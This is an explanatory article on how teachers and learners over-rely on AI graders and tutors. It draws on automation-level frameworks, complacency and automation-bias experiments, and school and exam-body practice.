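# Over-reliance and complacency when people monitor AI tutors and graders

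## AI tutors, AI graders and the people who check them

Schools, universities and exam bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to teach students and to mark their work. An AI tutor is software that gives a learner explanations, hints and responses during study. An AI grader is software that proposes or issues a mark or written feedback on work a student has handed in. Both make mistakes, and the institutions rely on a human reviewer to catch them. The reviewer may be a teacher, an examiner, a human tutor or the learner.

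Reviewers may well miss the AI's errors. Researchers who studied pilots and plant operators found that people check a machine less well the more reliable it seems. A teacher reviewing plausible AI marks on thirty essays is in much the same position as an operator whose control panel shows no problems, except that no alarm warns the teacher when a mark is wrong.

### How a trained scoring engine marks an essay

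The older kind of AI grader is the trained scoring engine, a program built only to predict the mark a human would give. Several American states use such engines to score the essays in their annual tests. The Massachusetts education department (DESE) describes its procedure in *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*.

People mark essays before the engine does. A contractor trains scorers on each essay question, using sample answers and a rubric that lists the criteria and what earns each point. A scorer who twice fails to mark a qualifying set accurately is not allowed to mark that question. The scorers then mark thousands of student essays, and the engine is trained on those essays and their marks.

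The software then turns every essay into numbers, such as its length, the range of its vocabulary, the frequency of grammatical slips, or more abstract measurements of the wording. In the simplest design, the predicted mark is a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x is one measurement of the essay and each w is a weight. A fitting procedure adjusts the weights until the predicted marks are as close as possible to the human ones. Many newer engines replace the sum with a neural network but are still fitted to human marks. The contractor then tests the engine on further human-marked essays. Once the engine is in use, human scorers mark any essay it cannot score and re-mark a sample of the rest.

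An essay-scoring engine of this kind learns to score writing only from the marks in its training data. It reproduces the habits of the people who gave those marks, and it is least reliable on essays unlike any in that data. According to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*, essays that the state's system identifies as "unusual" or "borderline" go to a human scorer. This leaves a gap, because the software that might misjudge an unusual essay also determines whether a person sees it.

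### How a language model marks from a rubric

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can mark student work without any marked samples. The grading software sends the model the question, the rubric and the student's answer, with an instruction to return a mark and comments, and then extracts the mark from the reply. A teacher can therefore use a language model on a worksheet she wrote that morning, which no trained engine could handle. But nobody has compared the model's marks with human marks on that worksheet. The teacher's own review has to replace the testing that a state does before it uses an engine.

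Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, followed 19 teachers in Washington state who tried the Colleague AI platform. Teachers set an assessment and could use the software to draft a rubric. The software then generated a score and comments for each student's work, which teachers reviewed before returning their own feedback and grade. Across 33 classrooms and 936 pieces of work, the median share of submissions with an AI score was 92%.

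Some of the mistakes that teachers reported were glaring. The tool scored some of a marine biology teacher's students out of 20 and others out of 10, on an assessment she had set at 10 points. She thought its written comments were fairly accurate but its scores were inconsistent. An engineering teacher found that it took off points for things not in the rubric. Of the 13 teachers who returned the survey, 18% (two or three people) called the feedback incorrect or misleading. These are only the mistakes that teachers noticed, and a wrong total is about the easiest kind to notice.

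### How an AI tutor produces a hint

A tutor that runs on a language model works in a similar way. The company behind it writes standing instructions, such as asking a question before explaining anything and holding back the final answer. When a learner types in a half-finished solution and asks what to do next, the software sends the model those instructions, the exercise, the conversation so far, and sometimes a worked solution. The model generates a likely continuation of that text, which the learner sees as the hint.

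This sequence does not guarantee that the model has solved the exercise correctly, though some products add a step for this. If the model misreads the learner's working or gets the mathematics wrong, its hint will be just as fluent as a good one.

FutureEd's *From the Field* reports that carefully designed AI tutors have raised achievement in controlled experiments by asking questions and personalising instruction. *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills* (Prothero, 2026) describes surveys by RAND, an American research organisation, in which 49% of middle school students and 61% of high school students used general chatbots, far more than used tools for tutoring or other specific purposes. A general chatbot in its ordinary mode answers the question, so any tutoring depends on how the student asks.

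### Formative marking, summative marking and the moment of checking

How much a wrong mark matters depends on its purpose. Formative marking, such as comments on a draft or feedback on a practice quiz, is meant to help the student learn. Summative marking, such as the grade on a final exam or a state test, certifies what the student has learned. In the Washington pilot, the teacher chose between the two. Students could read the AI's feedback and resubmit formative work, but they could submit summative work only once. Teachers valued the software's comments for formative work but distrusted its scores.

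The choice also affects when the teacher checks the AI's work. When students can read AI feedback and revise straight away, the teacher reviews it after they have acted on it. A proposed mark (the mark a system shows before a person confirms or changes it) is supposed to be reviewed before release. In England, the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence in schools* (2023) permits teachers to mark with AI but requires them to check that the output is accurate, and leaves final responsibility with them and their school. According to the BBC's *Teachers can use AI to save time on marking, new guidance says*, the department's training materials limit AI to "low-stakes" marking.

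American state tests combine machine and human scoring in different ways. In Massachusetts, a machine and a person both score every grade 10 essay. In grades 3 to 8, the machine scores first and people check 10% of responses. People check the rest only if a student, parent or school disputes the result after its release. In Texas, the Dallas school district disputed the scores of thousands of essays.

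An AI tutor's answers have to be checked during the conversation, when the learner is usually the only person there. Some teachers train students to do this. Texas Public Radio's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026) describes Michele Naber, a California biology teacher who has her class ask ChatGPT about an animal's features and habitat, then verify the answer against reliable sources. That works for facts a student can look up. A hint about the next step of a proof is harder to verify, because a learner who could tell whether it was right probably wouldn't have needed it.

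Many teachers have no formal guidance on using AI to grade or tutor. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Malek Ash and Senseman, reports a Gallup survey of 2,069 American public school teachers from February and March 2026. It found that 58% had no guidance on AI for grading and feedback, and 69% had none for one-on-one instruction or tutoring. Among teachers who had received guidance on grading, 54% said it neither encouraged nor discouraged using AI.

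### How many teachers and exam bodies use them

About six in ten American schoolteachers use AI for their work, and on most measures the share has stopped rising. Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) reported that 60% used it in the school year 2024–25, with 32% using it at least weekly. A newer Gallup figure, in Brenan's *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (2026), is 59%. Education Week's *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (2026) reports that 62% of teachers used AI tools in their classrooms in the autumn of 2026, compared with 61% a year earlier and 34% in 2023. But it also cites a RAND survey in which the use of AI for teaching mathematics jumped from 45% to 74% in a year. The number of teachers using AI may have levelled off while those who use it are using it for more tasks.

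Marking and tutoring are a small part of that use. In Gallup's April 2025 survey, 16% of teachers used AI at least monthly to grade or give feedback, and 75% never did. For one-on-one instruction, the figures were 14% and 80%. Teachers mostly used AI to plan lessons and make worksheets. These patterns may have changed since. Among teachers who graded with AI, 57% said it improved the quality of their grading and feedback. That is their own impression, and teachers who missed the software's mistakes could report the same improvement.

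Students use AI more than their teachers' marking habits would suggest. Prothero reports RAND surveys in which the share using it for homework rose between May and December 2025, from 30% to 46% in middle school and from 49% to 60% in high school. EdexLive's *AI use among school students rises, but higher-income families are pulling ahead* cites a later RAND study that put the share among 12- to 18-year-olds at 49% in May 2026, up from 40% a year earlier. RAND's *Higher-Income Parents More Likely to Use AI* (2026) gives 57% for teenagers in families earning $150,000 or more and 43% for those in families earning under $50,000.

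Exam bodies differ far more than teachers do in how much grading they leave to machines. In New Jersey, a machine alone scored about 90% of the essays in the state's 2025 tests, according to an education department spokesman quoted in the Government Technology article. Around 2016, the state gave every piece of writing one human and one automated score, and a second person read it if the two scores were far apart. For the new 2026 tests, the contractor, Cambium, assumed that a quarter of all responses would go to human scorers.

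England has taken the opposite approach to New Jersey, where a human marker checks the machine; in England, AI would check the human marker. Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework* reports that Ian Bauckham, the head of the exams regulator Ofqual, told MPs that AI is not yet ready for "sole marking" because it makes mistakes and is hard to challenge, though it can help to spot unexpected patterns in examiners' marks. In *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026), he repeats that people "must remain in charge", but acknowledges that AI already cuts costs and increases accuracy elsewhere in the qualification system.

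### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance means accepting a system's wrong output when the reviewer could have caught the error. A teacher over-relies on grading software if she confirms its mark of 12 out of 20 for an essay when it has skipped a second page that lies in front of her. Under-reliance means rejecting or reworking correct output, as when a teacher re-marks by hand thirty quizzes that the software had marked correctly. Declining to use AI is not in itself under-reliance. Joann Purcell, a mathematics teacher near Chicago, said in the Texas Public Radio story that she does not let AI write her questions because finding its mistakes takes so much effort that she might as well write the questions herself. That is a reasonable judgement if the AI does make those mistakes.

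Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Suppose an AI grader performs well all autumn, and in June the teacher confirms the final exam marks in one batch without opening a script. She is complacent even if every mark is right, because complacency depends on how much she checked, not on whether she missed errors. Skimming the marks on a practice quiz, however, may be enough if the system rarely errs, because little is at stake.

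Automation bias means giving a machine's advice more weight than the other evidence justifies. It can affect even a reviewer who reads every word. For example, a teacher might read an essay, think it worth 15, see that the AI grader proposed 11, and settle on 12, though she found nothing in the essay to change her mind.

These habits lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the reviewer misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, an AI grader highlights faulty calculations in lab reports but misses one, and the teacher overlooks it because it isn't highlighted. In a commission error, the reviewer acts on wrong advice, as when a student working on algebra changes a correct minus sign to a plus because an AI tutor marked it as an error.

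### Diffuse and delayed errors

A cockpit alarm concerns one aircraft and one crew, who can compare it with other instruments and usually know within minutes whether it was right. Cockpit automation can also fail silently, and much of the research on complacency concerns such failures. Even then, the aircraft drifts off its altitude or course, and somebody can see that on a dial.

Nothing about a mark two points too low shows that it is wrong. A student who deserved 13 out of 20 and got 11 has an ordinary mark, and she may put it down to a weak conclusion. If an AI grader marks 100,000 essays and gives one in fifty of them two points too few, 2,000 students get the wrong mark, but the average falls by only 0.04 of a point. If the errors fall at random, about 60% of classes of 25 contain no affected essay. A teacher who carefully checked her whole class would most likely find no errors and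 conclude, on good evidence, that the grader works. Errors like these are called diffuse because they are spread so thinly over students that no single case looks alarming.

A wrong hint from an AI tutor tends to be a delayed error, an error whose consequences appear weeks or months after someone accepted the output. For example, a student might read in a hint that an inequality keeps its direction when she multiplies both sides by a negative number. The explanation is clear, and she finishes her homework apparently satisfied. The mistake shows up in an exam two months later, if at all, and by then her teacher can blame it on nerves or poor revision.

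Some grading errors are both hard to notice and consequential. A slightly low mark on a placement test can put a student in a lower mathematics set the following year, where her results will look about right for that set.

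## Stages of automation in tutoring and grading

A reviewer's job depends on which parts of the task the software does. If a program only underlines spelling mistakes in an essay, the teacher still has to work out the mark, but if it displays a mark of 12 out of 20, she can agree without working anything out. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have developed scales to describe these differences, and education researchers have adapted them.

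### The ten-level scale

The best-known scale of automation comes from research on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people operate these vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how the work changes as a computer takes over more of it. They set out ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. The table paraphrases the shortened version that later researchers use and gives an example from grading for each level.

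| Level | What the computer does | An example from grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The teacher marks alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen shows every band in the rubric |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows the two likeliest bands |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The software suggests 12, and the teacher enters a mark herself |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The software releases the 12 when the teacher clicks "confirm" |
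| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | The software releases the 12 at six o'clock unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The software releases the 12 and emails her |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | She can look the mark up in a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer selects the case | She hears only about essays that the software flags |
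| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | She can neither see the mark nor change it |

If a busy teacher does nothing at level 5, the marks are not released, and her students will soon ask for them. At level 6 the marks go out anyway, and nobody can tell afterwards whether she looked at them. Level 9 is close to New Jersey's arrangement, in which the scoring system picks out unusual essays for people to score.

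A single scale of this kind works for a single decision, but grading involves several tasks, and software can do nearly all of one and none of another.

### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation. They meant the model to help designers decide what to automate and how far, because automation changes what people do and doesn't simply reduce their work.

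Suppose a student hands in a handwritten essay on the causes of the First World War, and the rubric gives up to five points for each of four criteria. An AI grader would grade it in the following stages.

- Gathering information: the software turns a scan of the essay into text.
- Analysing it: the software compares the text with the rubric and gives 4, 3, 3 and 4 points on the four criteria.
- Choosing an action: the software adds these up and proposes a mark of 14.
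- Carrying it out: the software releases the mark to the student.

An error can enter at any of these points. The software might read "1914" as "1974" and deduct a point for accuracy, mistake an opinion the student quotes in order to criticize it for the student's own view, or wrongly total the four scores as 12. Each error gives the teacher a plausible number, but they take very different amounts of work to find. She can check the addition in seconds. To find the misread date, she has to compare the text with the handwriting. To find the misread argument, she has to read the essay against the rubric, which is most of the work of marking it.

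The graders described so far divide the stages differently between software and people. In the Washington pilot, the software did the first three, and teachers reviewed its scores before returning a grade. In New Jersey, the machine does all four for most essays. England's exams regulator finds one use acceptable, which is spotting unusual patterns in examiners' marks. This is mostly analysis, and people still choose the mark.

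An AI grader that proposes a mark may automate more of the decision than its designers intend. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that systems meant to support a decision often automate it by accident. The person then risks becoming a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less. A teacher who sees the proposed mark before she reads the essay never has to form her own view, even though the mark counts only as a suggestion on the ten-level scale.

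### A tutor's hint at each stage

An AI tutor goes through the same four stages in a few seconds. Suppose a student has to solve 3(x − 4) = 18. Most of her class would multiply out the bracket to get 3x − 12 = 18, but she divides both sides by 3 and types x − 4 = 6, which is correct and quicker.

The tutor reads her line accurately. It then compares the line with the usual method and wrongly infers that she doesn't know how to multiply out a bracket. It picks a hint to suit that diagnosis and displays it: "Remember to multiply both terms in the bracket by 3." The hint is true and would have helped a student who had written 3x − 4 = 18. But it suggests to this student that her correct step was wrong, and she may well delete that step.

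Only the analysis stage failed, but the student sees just the hint. In an older tutoring program, a teacher might find the diagnosis stored as a separate entry. A tutor built on a language model can generate the hint directly, with no record of the misconception it is meant to address. The four stages still describe the task, but they no longer correspond to separate steps in the software that someone could inspect.

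### Why the learner is usually the only monitor

A mark can wait overnight for a teacher's approval with little harm, but a student who is stuck needs a hint right away. If thirty students each ask for ten hints in a forty-minute lesson, the tutor produces 300 hints, or one every eight seconds. A teacher who had to approve them all would have eight seconds to read each problem, the student's working and the hint, and would have no time to teach. A tutoring service can have human tutors review the model's messages before learners see them, but it needs enough tutors to keep up with the conversations.

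Most AI tutors act immediately. For the teacher, such a tutor works at about level 8, because it gives the hint and she can read the log later if she thinks of it. The learner receives the hint as a suggestion, as at level 4, and is free to ignore it. The learner is therefore the only person who can stop a wrong hint from doing harm, though she is badly placed to judge it.

### Molenaar's six levels

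In the OECD's *Personalisation of learning* (2021), Inge Molenaar, who studies learning technology, adapted the six levels of automation for self-driving cars to education. Her levels treat controlling the lesson and monitoring the technology as separate jobs that a teacher can hand over.

At level 0, the teacher controls everything. At level 1, teacher assistance, the software distributes materials or shows a dashboard of students' progress, but the teacher still makes every decision. At level 2, partial automation, the teacher hands particular tasks to the software. Snappet, for example, can select mathematics problems for each student and give feedback on the answers. The teacher monitors it throughout and spends the time saved on students who need more help.

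Level 3 is conditional automation. Molenaar's example is Cognitive Tutor, a mathematics program that selects problems and responds to each step of a student's work. The teacher still monitors it, and the software has to notify her when she should step in, for instance when a student progresses more slowly than expected. At level 4, high automation, the technology runs all the learning within one subject area, and the teacher doesn't have to control or monitor anything except in special cases that the system refers to her. At level 5, full automation, it replaces the teacher in every subject. Molenaar doubts that full automation will ever suit education and describes even level 4 systems as uncommon.

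The notification at level 3 can miss a student who accepts a wrong explanation. A struggling student will slow down, which the software can measure, but this student may speed up because she now has a rule she can apply to every problem. If the software also marks her answers by the same wrong rule, her scores won't trigger a notification either.

Level 4 involves no monitoring, on the assumption that the technology handles most situations in its subject well. A student who does her homework with a general chatbot also has no teacher monitoring her, but nobody has shown that the chatbot is reliable enough to justify this.

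Molenaar also names three functions that any such system needs. It has to detect what the learner is doing, diagnose what she knows and how she is likely to develop, and act by determining what would help her most. Detecting and diagnosing correspond to gathering and analysing information. Acting covers both choosing a response and delivering it. Combining these two steps matters little for a tutor, which does them together, but for a grader it obscures the interval between proposing a mark and releasing it, when most schools expect the teacher to check.

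### Cukurova's five levels of teaming

In *Towards Synergistic Teacher-AI Interactions with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Cukurova, Suraworachet and colleagues (2025) object that Molenaar's scheme only divides up tasks. They argue that dividing tasks makes work more productive, but that education also aims to make people, including teachers, more capable. Their own five levels describe how much a teacher and an AI system exchange with and learn from each other.

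In transactional teaming, the teacher requests a task, such as translating a worksheet, and the AI carries it out. In situational teaming, the AI collects data about the class and reports the results to the teacher, who combines them with her own observations to decide what to do. In operational teaming, she sets the goals or parameters and the AI acts on them. In praxical teaming, the AI also adapts to her feedback over time. In synergistic teaming, it can object to her instruction and explain why when its own assessment differs.

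The same grading software can fit several of these levels, and the teacher's work changes with each. If she pastes in thirty essays and asks for marks, the exchange is transactional, and she can only check the marks she gets. However, Cukurova and colleagues intended that level for small, repetitive tasks with little teaching content, where the result hardly depends on the circumstances. If the software only shows her that half the class misused a source, she still has to do the marking. If she supplies a rubric and tells the software how strictly to apply it, she has to check that her instructions made sense and that the software followed them.

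Praxical teaming poses a risk in marking because the system learns from both explicit feedback, such as ratings, and implicit feedback, such as the teacher's choices. If she confirms a batch of marks without reading the essays, the software may treat every confirmation as agreement, which would then affect how it marks the next batch.

Synergistic teaming might help catch errors, because an AI grader that flags a teacher's mark as doubtful gives her a reason to look again. It could also lead her to change a correct mark. The five levels classify the exchange between teacher and AI, so a school that used them to plan its marking would still have to decide who checks which essays.

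### What experiments found about more and less automation

Neither education scheme includes measurements of how well people catch errors at each level. The closest evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis in which Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments from fields such as aviation and process control. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers counted a system as more automated if it operated at a higher level within a stage or took over a later stage.

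Few of the original papers reported the sizes of their effects, so the researchers could not average them. They ranked the conditions of each experiment instead, by how much automation each had and by how well people performed, and calculated a correlation between the two rankings called Kendall's tau. With no ties, it is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of conditions in which the one with more automation also had the better result, and D is the number in which it had the worse one. An experiment with three conditions has three pairs. If performance improves with every increase in automation, τ is 1, and if it worsens with every increase, τ is −1. Conditions that did not differ significantly counted as ties, which require a slightly different formula.

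| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average τ with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| How heavy people found the workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing) | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally improved performance while it worked, but people coped worse when it failed. Wickens named this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The τ values measure how consistent the effects were, not how large, because a two-condition experiment with a significant difference gives a τ of 1 or −1 whatever the size of the difference.

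The trade-off seemed sharpest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that compared automation on either side of that line, τ was +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for performance after it broke down. Onnasch and her colleagues suggested that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, so people who no longer choose are less ready to take over. They advised leaving people some part in the choice wherever a breakdown would be serious, and this advice has become an argument for capping automation.

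The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it first appears. Only two of those six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, according to the meta-analysis's table. Their values were −0.82 and −1, which average about −0.9. Two experiments are enough to take the idea seriously, but not to establish a boundary for every kind of work.

### The dispute over level scales

Critics of level scales object to both the scales and the evidence. In 2013, Jeffrey Bradshaw and three colleagues listed the belief in levels of autonomy among seven myths about autonomous systems. The argument continued in a special issue of a human-factors journal. The special issue opened with a paper by David Kaber, an engineer who had studied levels of automation for years, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Kaber accepted that predictions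 from the scales had been inconsistent but wanted researchers to refine the scales and keep using them.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, thought that refinement would not help. They pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students. Two of those four studied people in their own occupations, air traffic controllers and airline pilots. The controllers performed about equally well with more or less automation, both in routine work and after a breakdown. The pilots did better in routine work with more automation, but their experiment gave no result on breakdowns. The findings of the meta-analysis might therefore hold for students who learned a laboratory task in a few hours but not for people who know their work.

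They also doubted that real systems can be ranked from less automation to more. Several airlines had trained pilots to use fixed levels of automation but later dropped the levels, because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off in many combinations. Grading software has the same problem. One teacher might turn on drafted comments and turn off proposed marks while another does the reverse, and neither plainly uses more automation.

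Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that researchers could answer some of Kaber's concerns about the model's use in design by simplifying parts of it and elaborating others. The four-stage model handles the example of the two teachers better than a single scale does, because it lets us describe each stage separately without ranking the systems as a whole.

The two sides then argued over an experiment reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), which tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The operators worked through safety procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. More support did not make them worse at handling failures, and by the experimenters' measure it improved their awareness of the situation.

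Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, conceded that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators, but argued that this experiment did not settle the matter. Their main objection was that the failure occurred in the simulated plant, where a valve did not close, while the computer guiding the operators kept working. One would expect the computer to help in that situation, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the computer itself fails or gives bad advice.

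They also noted that the experiment had no measure of routine performance and only eight crews in each condition. The awareness test measured whether operators knew which plant readings were important, not what the readings currently were. The operators' own ratings of how out of touch they had become with the process did fit the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues concluded that it was still unclear whether the effect applies to complex workplaces.

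Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson used three aviation safety events to argue that defining failure too narrowly or too broadly limits what the models can explain.

### How far the findings apply to marking and tutoring

A teacher who monitors an automated grader can face two kinds of problem. An essay may be confused, in which case a working grader may help the teacher with it, or the grader may give a clear essay the wrong mark. The lumberjack effect describes only the second kind, where the grader itself fails, and even that is a poor match for the experiments.

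The meta-analysis measured how well people did a task by hand after the automation had failed completely. When an AI grader fails completely, the teacher knows at once and can mark the essays herself. If the average result holds for teachers, one who has spent two years confirming proposed marks will mark essays by hand less well than one who has spent that time choosing marks with the software's help. That would matter during an outage in exam season, but it isn't the main risk.

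The main risk is that the grader keeps running but gives a wrong mark. In their meta-analysis, Onnasch and her colleagues measured situation awareness through direct tests of what people knew about the system and through errors such as following wrong advice. As automation increased, awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. These mixed results are the part of the meta-analysis most relevant to marking, and they are among its weaker evidence.

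The researchers also knew when the automation had failed, because they had arranged the failure themselves, so they could compare performance before and after it. A school has no such record, because a wrong mark looks like any other. It can measure the time that automation saves each week, but it counts undetected errors as successes.

The distinction between analysing and choosing plausibly carries over to grading. When a grader highlights the evidence for each criterion, the teacher has to decide on a mark and may notice while doing so that the evidence is wrong. A grader that proposes the mark lets her skip that step. The meta-analysis gives some reason to expect teachers to catch more errors with the first design, but it doesn't estimate how many more. To find out, researchers would have to give markers the same faulty analysis with and without a proposed mark and compare their detection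 rates.

The meta-analysis is even less useful for tutoring. The people in its experiments had learned to do the task by hand before the automation failed, so they could fall back on that skill. A student who needs an AI tutor to solve an equation hasn't learned to solve it yet.

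## Why people stop checking a system that is usually right

People who only watch a machine do a task get little practice at it, so they become worse at noticing the machine's mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial plants and flight decks in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She reported no experiment of her own but described several problems that experimenters later tested.

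### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge observed that engineers automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, including monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. Operators who no longer control the plant by hand lose the fine timing that made them good at it. They also lose knowledge, because people remember best what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on people who had learned the job by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

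Most teachers who review AI marks today have marked thousands of pieces of work themselves. A teacher who starts her career in a school where software proposes every mark may never develop the same sense of what a 12 out of 20 looks like.

Monitoring is also hard in itself. Bainbridge cited research showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. Plants use alarms for this reason, but somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working, and operators do not closely watch a system that has run well for a long time. One traditional remedy is to make operators log the readings, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a teacher can click "confirm" thirty times without noticing what they are confirming.

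If a plant installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has no good basis for judging those decisions. Bainbridge called judging them an "impossible task". Marking is easier to check, since a competent teacher can mark any essay herself and compare her mark with the software's, but that uses up the time the software was supposed to save. Bainbridge mentioned an experiment in which people did worse with a computer's help because they still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's.

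The half-hour limit may not apply to marking either, because an essay gives the reader more to think about than a dial that hardly moves. The loss of skill seems more likely to apply. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

### The complacency experiment

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). They tested 40 people in two experiments on a simple flight simulator. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives a more detailed account of what appears to be the main experiment, with 24 adults.

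Each participant did three jobs at once: she used a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window, pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them at a set level, and monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one gauge shifted from its normal position. Usually the computer detected the fault, turned on a red light and corrected it within four seconds. When it failed to detect a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key. If she didn't, the fault disappeared ten seconds after it began, apparently without any message that she had missed it.

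The researchers varied how many faults the computer caught.

| Computer's reliability | Faults it caught in each ten-minute block | Faults left to the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and high | 14 of 16 | 2 |
| Constant and low | 9 of 16 | 7 |
| Varying | 14 and 9 in alternate blocks | 2 and 7 in alternate blocks |

Everyone completed twelve blocks over four sessions. In the last two blocks the computer caught nothing at all, to imitate a complete breakdown.

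In the first block, people monitoring a computer with constant reliability and people monitoring one with varying reliability did not differ significantly in how many of the computer's misses they caught. The two groups differed in all eleven later blocks. The varying group's detection rate rose above 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. When the computer broke down, the constant group improved but never caught up.

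Both groups had detected faults well when they did everything by hand, so the constant group were not worse monitors to begin with. The groups also did equally well with the joystick and the fuel, so the constant group had not neglected the gauges to do better at those jobs. To explain the difference, the researchers borrowed the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed attitude to a device when they first encounter it, and that every similar encounter strengthens that attitude. A computer whose performance keeps changing gives people a reason to stay open-minded.

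In the main experiment, people monitored the computer better when its reliability varied than when it stayed constant. The varying group did better than the constant low-reliability group even though its computer missed fewer faults before the breakdown (45 compared with 70). The two constant groups did not differ significantly, although the computer missed 7 of every 16 faults in one and only 2 in the other. The experiment therefore did not show that people check a machine less the more reliable it is, which is how this research is often summarised. But with only 24 people divided among the conditions, the researchers could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect of reliability. An AI grader that makes about the same share of mistakes every week is like the constant condition, and no school would make its software less accurate in alternate weeks to keep teachers alert.

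When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability was constant. A steady record made them complacent only when they also had other tasks, as teachers reviewing marks between lessons usually do.

### Missed warnings and bad advice

The gauge experiment tested only whether people noticed failures that the computer had missed. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) counted both omission errors (missing problems that weren't flagged) and commission errors (following wrong advice). Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of an experiment that matches theirs.

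Eighty students used a flight simulator with a joystick task, gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers had warned these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right, so the students could have caught every error with a glance at them.

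| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed out of the six on which the aid was silent | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka and colleagues summarised the 1999 study by saying that people without the aid outperformed those with it. In the NASA report, that is true of the six events on which the aid gave no prompt. Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better, because it added about eleven correct responses and removed about six. A school that compared only the totals would rightly conclude that the aid helped, but would miss the errors it caused, which unaided people almost never made.

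The students followed the aid even though they believed it made mistakes. On average, they guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in giving instructions. They found the work as hard as the unaided students did and were no better with the joystick, so any attention they withdrew from the gauges brought no visible benefit elsewhere. Students who felt that the aid had taken over some of their responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

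In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Some students worked in pairs, some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and some were told that they must verify each one. None of these measures significantly reduced either kind of error. Students who learned about the two kinds of error beforehand made fewer commission errors, an average of 2.6 out of six compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. A notice on a grading screen that AI can make mistakes is much like the word "Verify", so this experiment gives little reason to expect it to work.

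Commission errors are harder to identify in marking than in a simulator, because teachers marking essays have no equivalent of a gauge that is always right. A teacher whose own mark differs from the system's may reasonably wonder whether she has missed something.

### Missing rare errors while looking for them

People also miss rare things even when they are actively looking for them. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people were also much quicker to decide that a picture contained none.

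*Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a similar result from a luggage-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Experience doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, and that most attempts to reduce it have had little success.

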